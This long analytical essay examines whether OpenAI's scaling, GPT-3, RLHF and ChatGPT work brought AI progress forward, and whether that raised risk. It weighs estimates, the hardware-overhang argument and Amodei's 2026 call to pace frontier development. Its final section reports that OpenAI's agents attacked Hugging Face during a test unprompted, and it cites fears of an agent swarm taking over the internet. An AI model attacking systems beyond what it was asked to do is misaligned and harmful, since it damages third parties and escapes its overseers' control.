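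Her reporting is good evidence that rivals were cautious, but GPT-3 did not require unlimited funding. Huawei announced a model of about GPT-3's size within a year. Google trained PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Even Meta's researchers, who had to scrape together their own compute, released a 175-billion-parameter model in May 2022. These developers could therefore build such models without the full support of their companies' leaders, though all of them had seen GPT-3 and might not have done so without its example.

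Hao's argument is also difficult for the critics to use because it is about OpenAI as a whole, while premise 3 is about some of its employees. If Altman's fundraising and the founders' money made the difference, much of the responsibility lies with people who were not safety-motivated researchers. A critic therefore has to add that OpenAI would not have pursued scaling so hard without Amodei's group. Hao gives some support for this, since it was Amodei who insisted on using all of Microsoft's chips at once.

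### Months or years

If OpenAI had never trained GPT-3, another company would probably have trained a model of its size several months to about two years later. The trend before 2020 suggests a delay near the short end, and the caution that Hao describes suggests one near the long end. If OpenAI had carried on without the safety group, the delay would probably have been shorter, because other leaders there also wanted a very large language model.

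A delay of years is easier to believe for the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. The boom depended on a company deciding to release a good chatbot to the public, which Google had declined to do. Google had been developing its chatbot LaMDA since at least 2021, and in February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, it announced a public chatbot called Bard that ran on LaMDA. Reluctance had evidently held Google back more than a lack of technology, and there is no way to tell how long it would have waited if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

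Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Neither was one of the safety-motivated researchers. Their product did not cause panic at Google or elsewhere, so it was not a full substitute for ChatGPT. But its release makes it less likely that, without ChatGPT, the public would have waited many more years to see what these models could do.

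### RLHF and the dispute about Schulman

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that as models improve, RLHF becomes more important and it becomes more certain that someone will develop it. He says his team did the work before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. When pressed in the comments to say who, he named Schulman, who he said had similar tastes in research and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, not RLHF.

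Habryka, who thinks Schulman was himself motivated by safety, did not accept him as an independent substitute. He said that RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's would be more persuasive evidence. As far as he knew, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built the system needed for RLHF except Anthropic, which he excluded because it had largely the same staff. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, in the spring of 2022 and initially kept it for safety research. Habryka thought that only a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was two and a half years, which helps his argument because rivals had longer to try RLHF.

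Schulman's later career gives Habryka some support. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he said he wanted to concentrate more on alignment. But this is better evidence of his interests in 2024 than in 2020, and he left Anthropic for another start-up about six months later. Besides a safety motive, Habryka's scenario requires safety researchers to have campaigned against RLHF, because he supposes that Schulman would have dropped the method if somebody had argued forcefully against it. If Christiano had simply worked on something else, Schulman would have heard no such argument and could well have gone ahead.

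Habryka overlooked another RLHF team, at DeepMind. In September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot built on Chinchilla. People compared Sparrow's answers and, separately, tried to trick it into breaking a list of rules. DeepMind trained reward models on the results of both and then applied reinforcement learning. It had therefore developed full RLHF for dialogue before ChatGPT came out, though it did not release Sparrow. This shows that the method did not depend on OpenAI. But Sparrow's senior author was Irving, and Leike had been involved in DeepMind's earlier work on RLHF, so Sparrow is weak evidence of what would have happened without the safety circle.

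LaMDA is better evidence on that point. Google paid people to rate its replies for quality and safety, trained the model to predict the ratings, and used the predictions to throw out unsafe replies and choose the best of the rest. This is much like RLHF, but without the reinforcement learning. In 2019 a group led from the Technical University of Darmstadt had gone further on a small scale, learning a reward from people's ratings of 2,500 news summaries and using reinforcement learning to train a summariser on it. The idea was thus available to people with no stake in AI safety, although no large company outside the circle had combined all the parts by the time ChatGPT was released.

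Habryka recalls, while warning that he may be misremembering, that before ChatGPT Christiano argued that if RLHF were really a bottleneck for commercial use, more people interested in capabilities would be working on it. If he said that, it fits badly with his later position. Those people were not working on RLHF and it turned out to be useful, which suggests that companies had missed something and that no substitute was on the way. Christiano could answer that RLHF was less useful on the models of 2019 than on those of 2022, so companies had little reason to look at it earlier. He also notes that a sufficiently good model might predict people's judgements without newly collected data. A late starter would then have had an easier job and could have caught up quickly.

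Christiano thinks that if nobody had adopted RLHF, it would most likely have been because cruder methods worked just as well, so its absence would not have delayed the products much. Schulman similarly thinks that repeated rounds of supervised training could have come close to ChatGPT. Christiano's absence alone would probably have changed little, but without the whole circle the full method would probably have arrived noticeably later, because nearly everyone who had applied it to large language models belonged to the circle or had worked with its members. A usable chatbot would have been delayed less, because Google had independently found a workable alternative.

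### Publishing the results

Researchers can be responsible for publishing a discovery even if others would soon have made it. Together, OpenAI's papers on scaling, GPT-3 and RLHF gave its rivals formulas, training settings and code, so a company that would have taken a year to work all this out could instead learn it by reading for an afternoon.

The effect of the scaling-law paper is the hardest to attribute to its authors. Baidu and Rosenfeld and colleagues had already published their results openly, and whoever found the remaining formulas would very likely have published them too. This defence is weaker for GPT-3, because few organisations could afford to train such a model and some of them kept quiet about their own. DeepMind, for example, waited a year to announce Gopher.

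Ideas also spread when people changed jobs. Hao reports that shortly after Irving joined DeepMind in October 2019, he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, arguing that language was the route to advanced AI and that language models should be scaled up. DeepMind gave this research more resources only after it saw GPT-3. It evidently found a working model more convincing than even an insider's argument. The API alone would have shown rivals that a model of GPT-3's size worked. The paper saved them trial and error, though it also passed on a mistake about how to divide compute.

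By 2023 several of the scaling researchers were running Anthropic, which had a stricter publication policy. The company wrote that it generally does not publish capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Such research includes work that makes large language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning algorithms. Kaplan's advice on dividing compute was meant to make training more efficient, and the GPT-3 paper described how to build a more capable model, so the 2023 policy would generally have ruled out publishing either.

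Anthropic's policy of withholding some research is in tension with the claim that rivals would soon have done the same work. If they were about to make the same discoveries, withholding a paper would hardly slow them down. Anthropic must think that publication makes some difference, though a few months would be enough to justify the policy, since a company loses little by keeping quiet. It also has an obvious commercial reason not to help its competitors. And in 2020, fewer companies were trying to build the largest possible language model and might have used the details. The policy is therefore not an admission that the earlier papers were a mistake. But OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, so when the researchers published the scaling laws and GPT-3, they were already familiar with the idea that publication could do harm.

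The policy's rule against publishing does not cover RLHF, which Anthropic places under "alignment capabilities", meaning methods of training AI systems to be more helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic accepts that such methods are often economically valuable. In April 2022 it released a large set of human comparisons from its RLHF work, which any developer could use to train a reward model. If Habryka is right that the lack of RLHF was delaying the sale of language models, this exception covers some of the most commercially useful research that the safety circle produced.

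## Estimates of how far progress was brought forward

Estimates of the speed-up range from a few days to several years, largely because people were estimating different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own work over four years. The largest estimates cover OpenAI as a whole, or everything the AI safety movement did to help found the leading laboratories. Some people also estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, while others estimated how much sooner a chatbot like ChatGPT did.

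Christiano and Habryka gave their figures in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the comments below it. The other figures come from three people who gave them in forum discussions in 2023, with less reasoning.

| Who | Cause | What came sooner | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks |
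| Habryka | ChatGPT, including the investment and competition it set off | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks |
| A forum user | Anthropic's existence, over about nine months to mid-2023 | Very powerful AI | 3 to 5 months |
| Another forum user | OpenAI's decisions to scale up GPT-2 and invest in RLHF | A chatbot like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years |
| Another forum user | The safety movement's influence on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | AGI | About 5 years |

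The person who guessed 3 to 7 years counted them as years lost before AGI, which follows only if everything after ChatGPT would have slipped by the same amount. Seven years is also hard to believe, because Character.AI and Google already had their own chatbots. The Anthropic estimate has a similar weakness. It rests mainly on a belief that competition from Anthropic made OpenAI release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early, and someone replied that it is a big leap from a product coming out some months early to transformative AI arriving that many months early.

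### Christiano's few days

Christiano would "wildly guess" that he sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added this estimate in a footnote long after publishing the post, because readers, including Nielsen, had understood him in very different ways.

The two figures agree, since 0.2 per cent of four years (1,461 days) is about three days and 0.5 per cent is about seven. The calculation assumes that bringing progress forward by a day in 2020 also brings the arrival of powerful AI forward by a day.

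He also guessed that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. If he was near the bottom of the hundred and contributed 0.3 per cent, the hundred together contributed at least 30 per cent. That is a large share for a hundred people, but possible in a field where a few laboratories trained the most important models.

The estimate is low partly because Christiano thinks that RLHF added little to the products of the time and that others would have developed it anyway. Rejecting either view would raise the estimate. He still wrote that, in some sense, a few tenths of a percent is a big acceleration for one person.

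### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

In early 2023, Habryka estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, mainly because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect. Christiano found the figure unreasonable and doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much.

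Habryka and Christiano had partly misunderstood each other, because Habryka meant investment across the whole industry. He estimated the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 5 per cent of the lower total and 2 per cent of the higher one. Christiano said he could probably agree to an increase of that size.

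He guessed that 2 to 5 per cent more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. He listed some things the answer depends on, including how fast investment was already growing, but did not show a calculation. A simple one gives similar results. If investment grows by a fraction g each year and something raises it permanently by a fraction s, it reaches any given level sooner by:

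time gained in years = ln(1 + s) / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth in investment | Time gained from 2% more | Time gained from 5% more |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.6 weeks | 11.4 weeks |
| 50% | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 100% | 1.5 weeks | 3.7 weeks |

AGI should be brought forward by less than this, because progress also depends on better chips and trained people, which extra money speeds up only partly. If investment doubles every year and accounts for half of progress, AGI arrives between about five days and two weeks earlier, close to Christiano's guess. If investment grows more slowly, AGI arrives several weeks earlier.

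A one-year increase in spending matters less. At the 2023 rate, $10 billion would have paid for 1 to 2.5 weeks of the industry's work. If the industry is spending three times as much when AGI is close, the same sum would pay for a third as much time.

Christiano's estimate for the ChatGPT release as a whole was one to four weeks. He said he had not thought about it much.

Habryka thought the extra money would do more damage than ordinary AI investment because a good part of it would go directly towards AGI. He therefore multiplied its effect by three to five, which turns Christiano's one or two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and even a small chance of a huge effect can make up most of an average. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a full year adds about five weeks. Habryka did not give a probability,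 but this one would bring the total to between 8 and 15 weeks, close to his own answer of 8 to 16. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, after a report that it had gained users faster than any previous consumer application.

The multiplier is reasonable in principle, but three to five may be too high. Much of the immediate response to ChatGPT was to put chatbots into search engines and office software, the kind of application Habryka thought mattered less.

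The total is also uncertain. One commenter tested it by supposing that four large technology companies each invested $50 billion. At $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment per person, each company could pay about 55,000 people to work on AI. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each, so the commenter thought $50 billion for all four together was more likely. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is almost 7 per cent. Another commenter thought the higher totals were easier to defend if they included AI chips.

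A narrower definition of AI investment therefore makes ChatGPT's share larger. But if only money aimed at AGI is counted, applying Habryka's multiplier would adjust twice for the difference between that money and other AI investment.

### Adding up the causes

Christiano also objected to Habryka's method of assigning credit. If ChatGPT was responsible for $10 billion, he asked, how much credit was left for OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's early decision not to scale up aggressively, and much else? He thought the method would explain far more variation in AI investment than there was.

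Habryka tried to show that his figure of $10 billion for ChatGPT was plausible. He supposed that investment could vary by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT would then account for 8 to 20 per cent of that amount, which seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years.

A reply pointed out that Habryka's calculation understated his own case. The variances of independent causes add up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, its variance is 100², or 10,000. A cause that typically moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10², or 100, so a hundred such causes would produce the full variance, even though their effects simply added together come to $1,000 billion. To have an effect of that size, ChatGPT would need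 to account for only 1 per cent of the variance. Habryka accepted the correction.

This reply does not fully answer Christiano, because the causes he cites are not independent. Without OpenAI there would have been no GPT-3 and no ChatGPT, so a critic who attributes the same $10 billion to each of the three counts it three times. But counterfactual effects can correctly add up to more than the total, as with the two founders who each made a company possible. The same commenter supposed that Google would not have made its extra investment without OpenAI's original demonstration of RLHF, or with different leaders. The demonstration and the leadership would then each deserve credit for the whole sum, but adding the two together would wrongly imply that Google spent twice as much.

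Christiano's better suggestion was to ask how many dollars of investment moved forward, and by how long. He thought GPT-4 would have caught the public's attention anyway, and OpenAI released it about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, companies would have spent most of the $10 billion a few months later anyway. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks would then require AGI to arrive earlier by at least half of that 15-week gap, and possibly all of it. The estimate is easier to defend if the race changed companies' behavior for years, or if GPT-4 would have caused less excitement without ChatGPT before it.

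### Whether small early gains compound

Critics have another reason to distrust estimates of days or weeks. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an early 2023 essay by people at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that progress often looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, so a small early speedup can have large effects later. It illustrates this with a graph in which a slightly higher curve reaches dangerous AI much sooner.

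Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the push in the graph was not small, since it equalled a third to a half of the time remaining. Another commenter said that if a jump in progress brings AGI in 10 years instead of 15, the jump must equal five years of everyone else's work.

Shah's rule was to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress, and to count that as the time lost. On an exponential, the level of capability after t years is:

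C(t) = C₀ e^(kt)

Here C₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate. If a discovery raises the level by a fraction j, AGI arrives ln(1 + j)/k years sooner, whether the discovery comes early or late.

Suppose capability doubles every year and AGI requires 1,024 times today's level, so it is ten years away. A discovery that raises capability by 10 per cent now would bring AGI forward by about seven weeks, and so would a 10 per cent improvement in the ninth year. The early discovery's lead grows from 0.1 to about 51 times today's level over nine years, but the field is also growing far faster in absolute terms by then, so the lead still equals about seven weeks of progress.

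The essay's defenders answered that if a discovery attracted, for example, $2 billion of investment now and the money compounded at 20 per cent a year, it would grow to about $12 billion in ten years. That is true, but if the rest of the field grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of the total stays the same. Shah asked why anyone should assume the discovery would be worth the same $2 billion if it came later.

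Another commenter thought early improvements might count for more if growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as capability improves. In the simplest version, a 10 per cent improvement ten years before AGI brings AGI forward by about eleven months, while the same improvement one year before brings it forward by about five weeks. However, the rest of the field would also have needed about eleven months to make the early improvement, so Shah's rule still gives the right answer. The rule works whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level of capability already reached.

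Early gains in AI progress can fade because progress also depends on building chip factories and training people, which take time however impressive AI looks. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* therefore suggested that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 might bring later milestones forward by only half a year. In a separate discussion, a former AI hobbyist argued that even if the safety movement had given AGI-focused research a ten-year head start, a world without the movement would reach AGI less than four years after ours, because cheaper hardware would let it catch up.

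A gain could also grow over time if it permanently sped up the field. If AGI were ten years away, making progress 1% faster would bring it forward by about five weeks, and by more if AGI were further away. This is the most plausible form of the compounding argument, and it fits Habryka's concern about a race better than it fits a single improvement in training.

A researcher at AI Impacts reported unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies, which suggested that a large advance did not change the later percentage rate of progress. This is limited evidence against the idea that the effect of an advance compounds or fades over time. But the dataset was small, the researchers had not done rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were close to exponential.

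### Investment since 2023

AI companies' spending and revenue grew very quickly in 2025 and 2026, which makes it hard to argue that the excitement over ChatGPT was a fad. Habryka's $10 billion figure now looks small compared with the market that followed. But Christiano would also expect this growth if investment mainly follows what the models can do. We cannot tell from these totals how much companies would have spent if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private or had trained it without RLHF.

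Rapid growth in spending can support a lower estimate. By the formula above, a 5 per cent increase in investment brings progress forward by more than 11 weeks if spending grows by 25 per cent a year, but by less than four if spending doubles each year. This supports the defence only if spending would have grown just as fast without ChatGPT. If ChatGPT caused much of the growth, treating it as a small addition to an existing trend leaves out most of its effect. Google's change of course after ChatGPT is some evidence for the critics here. The timing of such decisions is better evidence than the size of the industry several years later.

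### From one researcher to the whole group

Premise 3 is about the combined effect of the safety-motivated researchers at OpenAI, which none of the estimates in the table measures. Adding up the estimates for individuals would give too low a figure where colleagues could have replaced one another, as Irving or Amodei might have replaced Christiano on RLHF, and too high a figure where the same result needed each of them.

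Another comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* estimates the effect of safety research in general. The commenter assumes that safety researchers are 1 to 10 per cent of all AI researchers, and that they advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on them directly. Together they would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to progress, or at most about four days a year. The commenter had the impression that many people worried about AI would replace the tenth with a figure close to one, and would go as high as ten for good alignment work. With a figure of one, safety researchers would add 1 to 10 per cent, or roughly four days to five weeks a year.

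GPT-3's effect is best estimated by starting from how much later another company would have trained such a model if OpenAI had not, which was probably several months to about two years. An average over all safety research is a poor guide, because the people who led GPT-3 were advancing capabilities directly and had far more compute than most researchers. If half of that delay carried through to AGI, OpenAI's work on GPT-3 brought AGI forward by between a few months and a year. The safety group's share would be smaller, since others at OpenAI also wanted a very large model, but it could easily be months. The one-half figure is a guess about progress in 2023, and nobody has tested it on the earlier period. Christiano's estimate of a few days could still be right for his own work and far too low for the group's.

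## Whether faster progress increased the risk

Premise 4, that earlier arrival raises the risk, seems obvious because people who worry about AI need time to learn how to make it safe, and a speed-up of a few months leaves them less. The usual reply is that some months matter more than others. If faster progress in 2020 slowed later progress, or gave people better warning of it, the researchers may have traded less valuable time for more valuable time.

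### The hardware-overhang argument

The most common version of this reply is the argument about hardware overhang, or unused computing power. It has five steps:

1. Chips get cheaper over time, whether or not anyone uses them to train large AI models.
2. If AI developers hold back, the gap grows between the computing power they use and the computing power they could buy.
3. Eventually some developer decides to close the gap, and can do so within months because the chips already exist.
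4. Abilities that would have appeared over several years then appear almost at once, and researchers and governments have little time to respond.
5. A developer who scales up early uses the spare computing power while models are still weak. After that, everyone has to wait for new chips and bigger budgets.

Suppose the first AI system able to transform the economy takes $10 billion of computing to train at today's prices, and nobody can spend more than $100 billion on one training run. A developer who builds the system today can scale it up at most tenfold. If everyone waits, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, in just under seven years the same system will cost $1 billion to train. Whoever builds it then can immediately scale it up a hundredfold. Christiano accepts this reasoning and sees building powerful AI while it is still expensive as a benefit of faster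 progress.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz say it is plausible that the overhang is smaller now than it will be later. If so, an early takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it) would be slower. But they point out that an early takeoff is the safest kind only if time during takeoff is also worth more than the time people give up beforehand.

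OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far more chips than researchers normally used, which is some evidence that the overhang was real. But the jump in size from the next-largest model in the series was the kind of abrupt step that people who make the overhang argument want to avoid. A jump is much less dangerous when the resulting model can barely do arithmetic, so the researchers can still say that they used up the spare chips at a safe time. The argument does not justify skipping the intermediate sizes, though, because the colleagues who wanted to go in stages would have used the same chips more gradually.

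Christiano makes a similar case for RLHF, but his concerns the unused ability of existing models. In a passage that *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes and disputes, he writes that without RLHF people would underestimate AI for longer, and that change would be "faster and more abrupt" once they realised their mistake. He considers RLHF an especially poor thing to hold back because it is fairly obvious and quick to develop, so others would soon make up the delay.

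The essay replies that bringing out a model's hidden abilities is no different from discovering new ones. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to reason step by step before it answers. According to the essay, a small circle of hobbyists knew the trick for a few years before the laboratories did, and the delay slowed progress drastically. Christiano answered that the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect.

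In the same discussion, an OpenAI researcher described a hypothetical case in which closing an overhang would clearly be good. AGI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button delivers five years of progress at once, followed by a five-year halt. AGI still arrives on the same date, but people can study much stronger systems five years early. This reasoning holds only if somebody would have closed the overhang anyway and if closing it early attracts no extra money or ideas. GPT-3 and ChatGPT clearly fail the second condition, so their early arrival must have had some downside.

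### Objections to the overhang argument

One objection is that the supply of chips depends on the demand for AI. A critic on the AI safety forums wrote in 2023 that excitement over large models was making the overhang larger than it would otherwise have been at any later date. Chipmakers had started to design products for these models, and engineers were learning how to run them on large clusters. The critic would have preferred that neither had happened. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, became about a hundred times more valuable between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and early 2024, which gave it strong reason to make more chips.

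By 2023 AI chips were scarce. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, said they were considerably harder to get than drugs. This fits the overhang argument, which predicts that early scaling will use up the spare supply. But once chips were short, developers could scale further only by paying someone to make more, and the overhang argument gives no reason to do that.

Another objection is that any developer in a race can use this argument. Each can say that if it holds back, somebody less careful will use the chips, and then scale up just as recklessly as the imagined rival. One reply is that a single developer who steps aside slows progress only slightly, whereas regulation could slow everyone. That is fair, but it assumes that rivals would soon have done the same work. Regulation can also create an overhang. Hadshar and Lintz give the example of a ban on large training runs, during which chips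 would keep piling up.

Sam Altman's use of the argument shows how easily it can serve a company's interests. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, he wrote that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to adapt. He added that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, and gave "less of a compute overhang" as one reason. A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1 per cent of that would have nearly doubled a year's worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment.

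Critics said that worrying about an overhang was inconsistent with trying to increase the supply of chips so much. One of Altman's defenders answered that huge investment makes a slow takeoff more likely. Christiano had once described a slow takeoff as one in which the world is already spending something like trillions of dollars a year on AI and its hardware when the most rapid change begins, so that few cheap improvements remain. The defender's position is coherent, but it differs from Altman's essay, which argued for moving early because computing power was still limited. Altman's later plans do not refute the overhang argument, and the researchers who scaled up GPT-3 had left OpenAI by then.

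How much the argument is worth also depends on what is holding AI back. Another forum user compared two deliberately extreme models:

| What limits progress | Effect of building GPT-3 early |
|---|---|
| Only the price of computing | AGI arrives on the same date, and people get earlier warning and earlier systems to study |
| Only new ideas and the willingness to try expensive old ones | AGI arrives sooner, because OpenAI has completed one of the necessary steps ahead of time |

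The person who compared the two models thought the real world was closer to the second, and that OpenAI had therefore done mostly harm. The scaling laws are evidence for the first model, since they show that more computing power reliably produces better AI. But developers can get more computing power by spending more as well as by waiting for prices to fall, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT led companies to spend more. If the first model included this extra spending, it would also predict that AGI arrives sooner.

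### Christiano's balance

In a 2022 comment on Hilton's post about OpenAI, Christiano compared the benefit of a smaller overhang with some of the downsides of faster progress. He thought the overhang effect had been real, and guessed it was larger than the total benefit of the extra direct work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower five years earlier.

One reader took him to mean that OpenAI's early capabilities work had made AI safer overall. Christiano explained that the benefit exceeded that particular cost but that other costs were larger still, such as the safety community having less time to grow. His order was therefore:

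direct safety work lost < benefit of a smaller overhang < other costs of speed

He concluded that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI and had not adequately considered this significant downside. He attributed the overhang argument's popularity within OpenAI largely to motivated reasoning, or to the company favouring people and ideas that suited it. He also thought that the company's critics on the forum greatly overestimated the harm, and he suspected that the speed-up did not dominate OpenAI's overall effect on the world.

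Christiano guessed that a year of acceleration reduces humanity's chance of survival by less than 1 per cent. If he meant one percentage point, three months of acceleration would reduce it by less than a quarter of a point. A quarter of a point is equivalent to 20 million deaths in a world of 8 billion people, without counting future generations. Christiano also noted that about 1 per cent of people die each year. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and who expects powerful AI to prevent many of those deaths, could reasonably think that the benefit of a year's acceleration outweighs the risk.

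In early 2023 Christiano offered a simple way to do the calculation, for the case in which AI becomes a year more advanced but AGI arrives only half a year sooner. People lose a year now and get half a year back later, so they break even if a later year is worth twice as much as an earlier one. More generally, if a fraction f of the early gain carries through to the date of AGI, a later year has to be worth 1 / (1 − f) times as much:

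| Share of the early gain that carries through | How much more a later year must be worth to break even |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 100% | Never breaks even |

Christiano thought later years were worth considerably more to safety research than earlier ones, because companies and governments put more effort into safety as the danger gets closer and researchers have more relevant systems to study. He believed work done closer to a catastrophe would be at least ten times as valuable as most of the safety community's work at the time, though he put the average ratio lower.

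Even so, he thought faster progress had probably gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3. He wrote that the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because later scaling would have been slower and people would have had longer to respond. He thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind and decide that faster progress was still helpful in 2023.

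The essay's defenders agreed there had been a turning point but placed it around GPT-2. The two sides' dates were only about 15 months apart, but most of the disputed scaling work falls within that period.

They had different reasons for choosing these dates. The essay's defenders thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to large, general models, which they considered one of the less safe ways to build AI. Without those successes, they argued, researchers might have settled on smaller, more specialised systems. That is possible, but the spare chips would still have been available to anyone who discovered scaling later.

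### Public attention and the race

ChatGPT both impressed and alarmed people. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That spring the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in England. Some people who had criticised OpenAI for speeding up AI progress found these responses reassuring, and one forum user thought they meant the company had reduced extinction risk overall.

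The same release also set off the race between Google and Microsoft. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka estimated $10 billion of extra investment, roughly 80 times the British government's £100 million. The comparison is not quite fair, since laws and inspections are much cheaper than data centres. It is harder to estimate how many people took up AI safety because of ChatGPT. Some of the people it drew to the subject went to work on capabilities, and OpenAI itself began with people who were worried about AI.

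One critic of the public-awareness argument argued that some of the good effects that followed a release would have happened without it. In the critic's view, some other product would eventually have alarmed the public, and if AI had progressed more slowly in the meantime, people would have had at least as much warning before it became dangerous. Another person compared giving OpenAI credit for the warning to thanking a messenger for news of a problem he had helped to cause.

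A defender could answer that releases in quick succession gave a more effective warning. ChatGPT, the Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all came out within four months, which made the speed of progress hard to miss. One forum user thought that Google was only about six months from releasing something similar, but that a slower series of releases might have let people get used to each advance without becoming alarmed.

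The estimates of ChatGPT's effect on timelines allow a rough check, if we assume that GPT-4 would have caused the same alarm by itself 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, the public gained 11 to 14 weeks of warning. On Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one. The warning period therefore probably got slightly longer, even on a critic's figures. But this measures only the period's length, and competition may also have made companies less careful during it.

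In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers that might one day make it change its policy of releasing each new system. By then, Google had responded to ChatGPT with its own chatbot.

### What a year is worth now

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down, for two reasons. First, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

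He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment. He does not propose to stop training. He wants companies to admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries, and eventually seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

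Amodei followed this in November with proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. According to *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a trial rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

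Six weeks is a small part of the year or two he hopes for, and some people think even two years would be far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

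Governments showed little interest at first. President Trump rejected a slowdown, though the heads of OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay, the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026).

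A slowdown could itself create an overhang, because chipmakers would keep producing while developers held back. This is not a decisive objection to Amodei's proposal, since he would keep training going and thinks current models are already well worth studying. But regulators would need to watch the supply of chips as well as the pace of training, or a developer who left the agreement could move ahead very quickly.

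Amodei's argument is a partial defence of the researchers of 2018–2020. He writes that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were weaker still. If the researchers brought every later stage of AI forward by six months, the period between the first models worth studying and the first critically dangerous ones would start earlier but last just as long. By Amodei's reasoning, the world would have lost only six months of work on models too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

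But time is useful for more than alignment experiments. Governments need years to pass laws and negotiate treaties, and a new research field needs years to train people, which is why Christiano thought that the lost time for growth outweighed the overhang benefit. If the early work helped to start a race, it may also have shortened the later, more valuable period. Amodei has a stake in the question, since he runs a company that was building models during the years when he says a pause made little sense.

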